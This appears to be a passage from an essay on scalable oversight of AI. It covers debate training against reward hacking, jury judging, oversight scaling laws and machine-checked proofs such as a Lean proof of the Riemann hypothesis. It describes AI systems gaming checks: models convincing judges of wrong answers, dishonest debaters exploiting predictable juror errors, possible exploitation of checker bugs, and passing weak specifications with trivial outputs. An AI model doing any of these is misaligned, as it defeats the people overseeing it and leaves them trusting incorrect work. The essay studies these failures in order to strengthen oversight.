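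*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on harder mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on another model's judgements. The model being trained, called Alice, solved a problem, and a second copy, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker, fixed judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the comparison version, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

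Without Bob, Alice soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

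of the difference. The higher peak matters less than the fact that it lasted. In a field with no answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Debate also trained more slowly, which may account for some of the delay before accuracy fell.

This worked only when Bob's criticisms had a length limit. In early runs without one, they grew longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it can also stop Bob from explaining a complicated flaw. He might have room to describe a subtle interaction between a coating and a sensor but not to give the evidence for it. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

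More rounds can also help. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge led to faster hacking, and that letting Alice reply to Bob compensated for this. The post *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a similar benefit from extra rounds when selecting the responses the judge rated highest from several candidates. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but this is probably because their debaters weren't trained or selected to exploit the judge. The post also found that optimising both debaters was no better than optimising the proposer against a fixed critic.

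### Is a jury harder to hack?

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists many reasons why human judges make systematic errors, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and called urgently for solutions. Carro and colleagues describe an argument that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, because a debater would have to fool most of the jurors at once with the same argument.

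Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose a dishonest debater can steer a debate towards any of 50 claims about heart failure, and a cardiologist would misjudge each with probability 10%. If the debater can predict the cardiologist's mistakes, the chance of finding at least one to exploit is $1-0.9^{50}$, or more than 99%. Now let five cardiologists vote. If they err independently, most of them misjudge a given claim with probability

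$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.1^i\,0.9^{5-i} \approx 0.0086,$$

and the chance that the debater finds at least one such claim among the 50 falls to about 35%. But if all five would misjudge the same 5% of claims because they trained on the same textbooks, the chance is at least $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

Carro and colleagues' experiments didn't test juries against debaters that look for the claims most likely to fool a jury, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

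None of these experiments used specialists from different fields as jurors. Carro and colleagues recruited people without expertise in the topics, and Liu and colleagues' judges were online participants reading detective stories. On a panel with one member per field, the other members can outvote the specialist who understands the question, so a debater could win by convincing them and ignoring the specialist.

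Weighting votes by confidence might prevent this. It made little difference in the lay juries, but it could matter much more when one member knows more than the rest. It would fail if a debater could make the outsiders confident, and persuasive arguments may do so, since consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Sending each question to specialists in its field avoids the problem, but the panel then needs several specialists per field, because a single juror's predictable mistakes would go unchecked. For a question that spans two fields, there may not be enough people to form a jury.

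### As the gap in ability widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the difference in ability between judge and debaters. They rated AI models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the judge has a score of $E_G$ at a particular game and the opponent has $E_H$, the judge's side wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

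A judge whose score equals its opponent's wins 50% of the time, and a judge 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model also had a general score from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues plotted the models' skill at each game against this general score.

In debates about common misconceptions, judges with more general ability judged better, but debaters with more general ability weren't noticeably better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge helps and that a stronger debater doesn't make the judge more likely to be wrong. When both debaters improve, so does the one arguing for the truth. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a third, neither judges' nor debaters' performance changed much with general ability.

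They also estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, debate succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time, even with the best number of steps. The other three games, which included finding hidden flaws in computer code, had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable with debate's, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. As the gap widens further, the estimate for debate approaches the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

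These figures come from AI models prompted to play a role, and a single general score doesn't distinguish depth from breadth. A cardiologist might rank far below a broad system in general ability and still equal it on a question about heart failure. The gap between them is much larger when the cardiologist has to judge how tissue growth and a stiffening coating affect each other, and Engels and colleagues' results suggest that a debate between stronger systems would not make up for it.

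## What happens when the work is too large for any panel to read?

Panels, juries and debates all need people who can follow at least part of the system's argument. Two famous mathematical proofs were too large for even a group of experts to check in full. Software checked both arguments, and people only had to make sure that it was checking the right claim. The method is very reliable, but it requires someone to write down exactly what a correct result is, and nobody can do that for something like the implant plan.

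### Twelve referees and three gigabytes

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills a larger share of space than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in August 1998, having done part of the work jointly with a student, Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results.

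The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. They ran a seminar on it and checked many of its steps, some of which took weeks, and found them correct. In 2003, after about four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

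The panel's referees had the right expertise but ran out of time, which is the difficulty Shlegeris expects with early powerful AI systems. Spot checks can't replace a full reading, because one false step can invalidate a proof. If exactly one step was false and the referees had checked a random tenth of the steps, they would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

In 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the whole proof so that software could check every step against the rules of logic. He expected it to take about 20 years of work. He and 21 colleagues finished in August 2014 and published the result in 2017. Checking one part, a long list of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

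The statement they proved is short. Let $V$ be any set of points in space with no two closer together than 2, so that balls of radius 1 centred on them don't overlap. Then there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $r \ge 1$, the number of these points within distance $r$ of the origin is at most

$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

For large $r$ the second term hardly matters, so the balls fill at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} \approx 74\%$ of space. A mathematician can see fairly quickly that this is what Kepler meant, without reading any of the three gigabytes.

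### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Hales's team spent eleven years translating an existing proof, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude was already in Lean when he released it on 20 November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the work took about six weeks and produced no paper, only a four-page note and 175,187 files of code. The files contain about 17 million lines and no comments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

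The argument is very broad, even by the standards of mathematics. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge himself hasn't mastered large parts of it. At ten seconds per line, one person would need about 47,000 hours, or 30 working years, to read the code once without checking anything.

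Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, rather than a subtly different one?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checking software?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first requires people who know the mathematics.

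### Reading the statement

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function $\zeta(s)$, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The formal version is that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad\text{and}\quad s \neq 1, \quad\text{then}\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This definition was already in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the statement easier to prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause, along with the rest of the roughly twenty lines a person has to read. Without the clause excluding negative even numbers, for example, the statement would be false, because $\zeta(-2) = 0$ and the real part of $-2$ isn't ½.

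The clause $s \neq 1$ was missing when David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.977. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. The value isn't 0, so adding the clause changed nothing, but Loeffler couldn't have relied on such luck in general.

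Twenty lines is also an underestimate of what people have to read, since the symbol for the zeta function has its own definition elsewhere in Mathlib, which depends on others. Someone who doubts those definitions can test them indirectly. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with earlier Lean work to prove Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of a whole number $n$, then for every $n$ above 5,040,

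$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln \ln n,$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is a standard constant. For $n = 10{,}080$ the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,878. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function or complex numbers, so it would be hard for a mistake in their definitions to go unnoticed in both statements.

### Checking the checkers

Lean code can assume statements as well as prove them, so a dishonest author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a search for such tricks. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) on which the main theorems rest. A human reader who checked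 those declarations with 99.999% accuracy would still make about 15 mistakes.

Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, but the verdicts come from the checking programs. Rubinstein also published the scripts, so anyone who distrusts Claude can repeat the checks without it.

Lean's kernel could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and several turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner hasn't seen a system do this without being told to, but built a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement. The volunteers used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. These probably share fewer mistakes than a panel of language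 models does, and a false proof would have to get past all of them.

On 21 November, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they answered Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that its main theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero".

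Some of the slower checks were still running when Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. By 26 November it had passed checks by all six kernels Rubinstein tried. The theorem statements kept the same wording, so nobody had to work out again what they meant, although the new proof used a newer release of Mathlib in which some underlying definitions had changed.

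### A manuscript for human readers

On the day Alpöge released the proof, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo containing a proposed proof, written without AI, of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Vakil (2026) explained in *Hurried Announcement* that the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been for Masullo to spend another year improving it.

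大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Masullo began the work twelve years earlier and that Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said these problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof. Number 10's *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (2026) quotes Conrad describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". As of late November, nobody had shown that the manuscript's method works.

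| Proof | Size | How people checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, 1998 | 250 pages and 3 GB of programs and data | Twelve referees for about four years | "99% certain", not certified |
| Kepler, 2014 | A full rewrite for software | Software, after eleven years of translation | Confirmed |
| Riemann, Alpöge and Claude | 17 million lines | Software, within a day | Confirmed |
| Generalised Riemann, Masullo | 940 pages | An expert for months, then readers with AI models | Under revision |

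The comparison is hard on Masullo, whose draft became public a year early because of Alpöge's announcement. Expert readers can also do things that software can't, such as give extensive feedback, as Conrad did for Masullo, and judge whether a flawed argument contains an idea worth saving. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doubts that the proof will succeed but gives little weight to the AI reports, because models often raise serious-sounding objections to errors that are easy to fix.

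### Judging the statement instead of the argument

To accept the Lean proof, people had to understand the statement being proved and trust the checkers. Neither task would have been harder if the argument had drawn on ten more branches of mathematics, so the proof didn't need a panel that covered every field it used. The argument's depth didn't matter either, because a kernel applies fixed rules and can check an argument that no number theorist could have found.

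The method also deals with cross-field errors, because a formal proof must state every assumption. If the implant plan were a formal proof, the system would have to prove from the facts about the coating that the sensor's response never changes, and it would fail.

Checking a formal proof with software verifies its conclusion, but not a written summary of the argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which shows that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results doesn't correspond to the written proof. A panel that read only the written proof would be judging an argument that the software never checked.

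Richard DeMillo, who wrote the *Number 10* post, is much more sceptical of machine checking and mentions critics who found vacuous definitions in the middle of Alpöge's proof. But even if some of those definitions are vacuous, they can't make the kernel accept a false conclusion, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel checks every step leading to it.

### A proof that nobody understands

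In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that such a proof fails at much of what proofs are for. They argue that a proof should contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and build on, and should give each reader a reason to believe the result that doesn't depend on anyone's word. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that many people regard formal proofs as the ideal for certainty, but they want more from a proof than certainty.

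Many mathematicians share at least some of this concern. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

Persiflage replies that a proof used to come with its author's understanding, but the two are now separate. Alpöge could hardly have been expected to throw the proof away because he didn't understand all of it. Persiflage says "the work on RH can begin" now that the proof is public and others can try to read it.

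Some of that work began the day after the release, when Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof, written with AI models, and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. The guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. This reply seems right about whether to publish, but it assumes that people will eventually understand the argument, which nobody can be sure of yet.

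De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is only partly right here. Nobody has to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the result, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks or write a new checker. People who do this still have to trust software and hardware, but the Kepler referees would have had to trust one another if they had split up the steps.

Losing the explanation matters less to an overseer than to a mathematician, as long as the statement covers everything important. If it doesn't, understanding the explanation might reveal the omission. An overseer who knew why the implant's alerts came on time would know that they depended on the coating, and might ask how it ages. They would have no reason to ask if they knew only that the software had passed a check.

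### Writing the specification

A specification is an exact statement of what counts as a correct result. In mathematics it is the theorem, and for some software it is nearly as short. A program that sorts a list of numbers is correct if it outputs the same numbers in increasing order. A more ambitious example is Con-leche, which has to reject every false proof.

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, which people tend to notice because nobody can meet it. If the programmer specifying a sorting program forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct, and an AI system looking for the easiest way to pass might well produce it. This is much like judge hacking, but the system exploits a gap in the specification instead of a mistake by the judge.

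Medical plans and public policies have no such specification. A kernel can't check whether a patient will be better off, and doctors can't list in advance everything that would make the patient worse off. People also disagree about what a policy should achieve. A proof could still cover part of a plan, such as the implant's software, but the engineer would have to know what needs to be proved.

Suppose the cardiologist wants an alert whenever the pressure in the artery exceeds 30 millimetres of mercury. Let $P(t)$ be the true pressure at time $t$ and $k(t)$ the share of it that the coating passes on, so the sensor measures $S(t) = k(t)\,P(t)$. The software divides this by a constant $k_0$ set at the factory. Working alone, the engineer would probably write the specification as

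$$\text{if } \frac{S(t)}{k_0} > 30, \text{ send an alert.}$$

The software meets this perfectly, and every checker would accept the proof. But the cardiologist's requirement is

$$\text{if } P(t) > 30, \text{ send an alert.}$$

The two are equivalent only while $k(t) = k_0$. If the coating passes on 8% less pressure after a year, the software doesn't send an alert until the true pressure reaches $30/0.92 \approx 32.6$.

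To write the second version in a form that software can check, the engineer needs a formula for $k(t)$ from the materials scientist. The cardiologist has to decide how late an alert can safely be, and the statistician has to decide how often the device may fail to give one, since no sensor is perfect. Someone also has to realise that the requirement should be about the pressure in the artery instead of the number the software calculates. Using the calculated number would repeat the earlier cross-field error, which the panel now has to find before any proof begins. If tissue growth also changes $k(t)$ in a way nobody has studied, the panel can't finish the specification.
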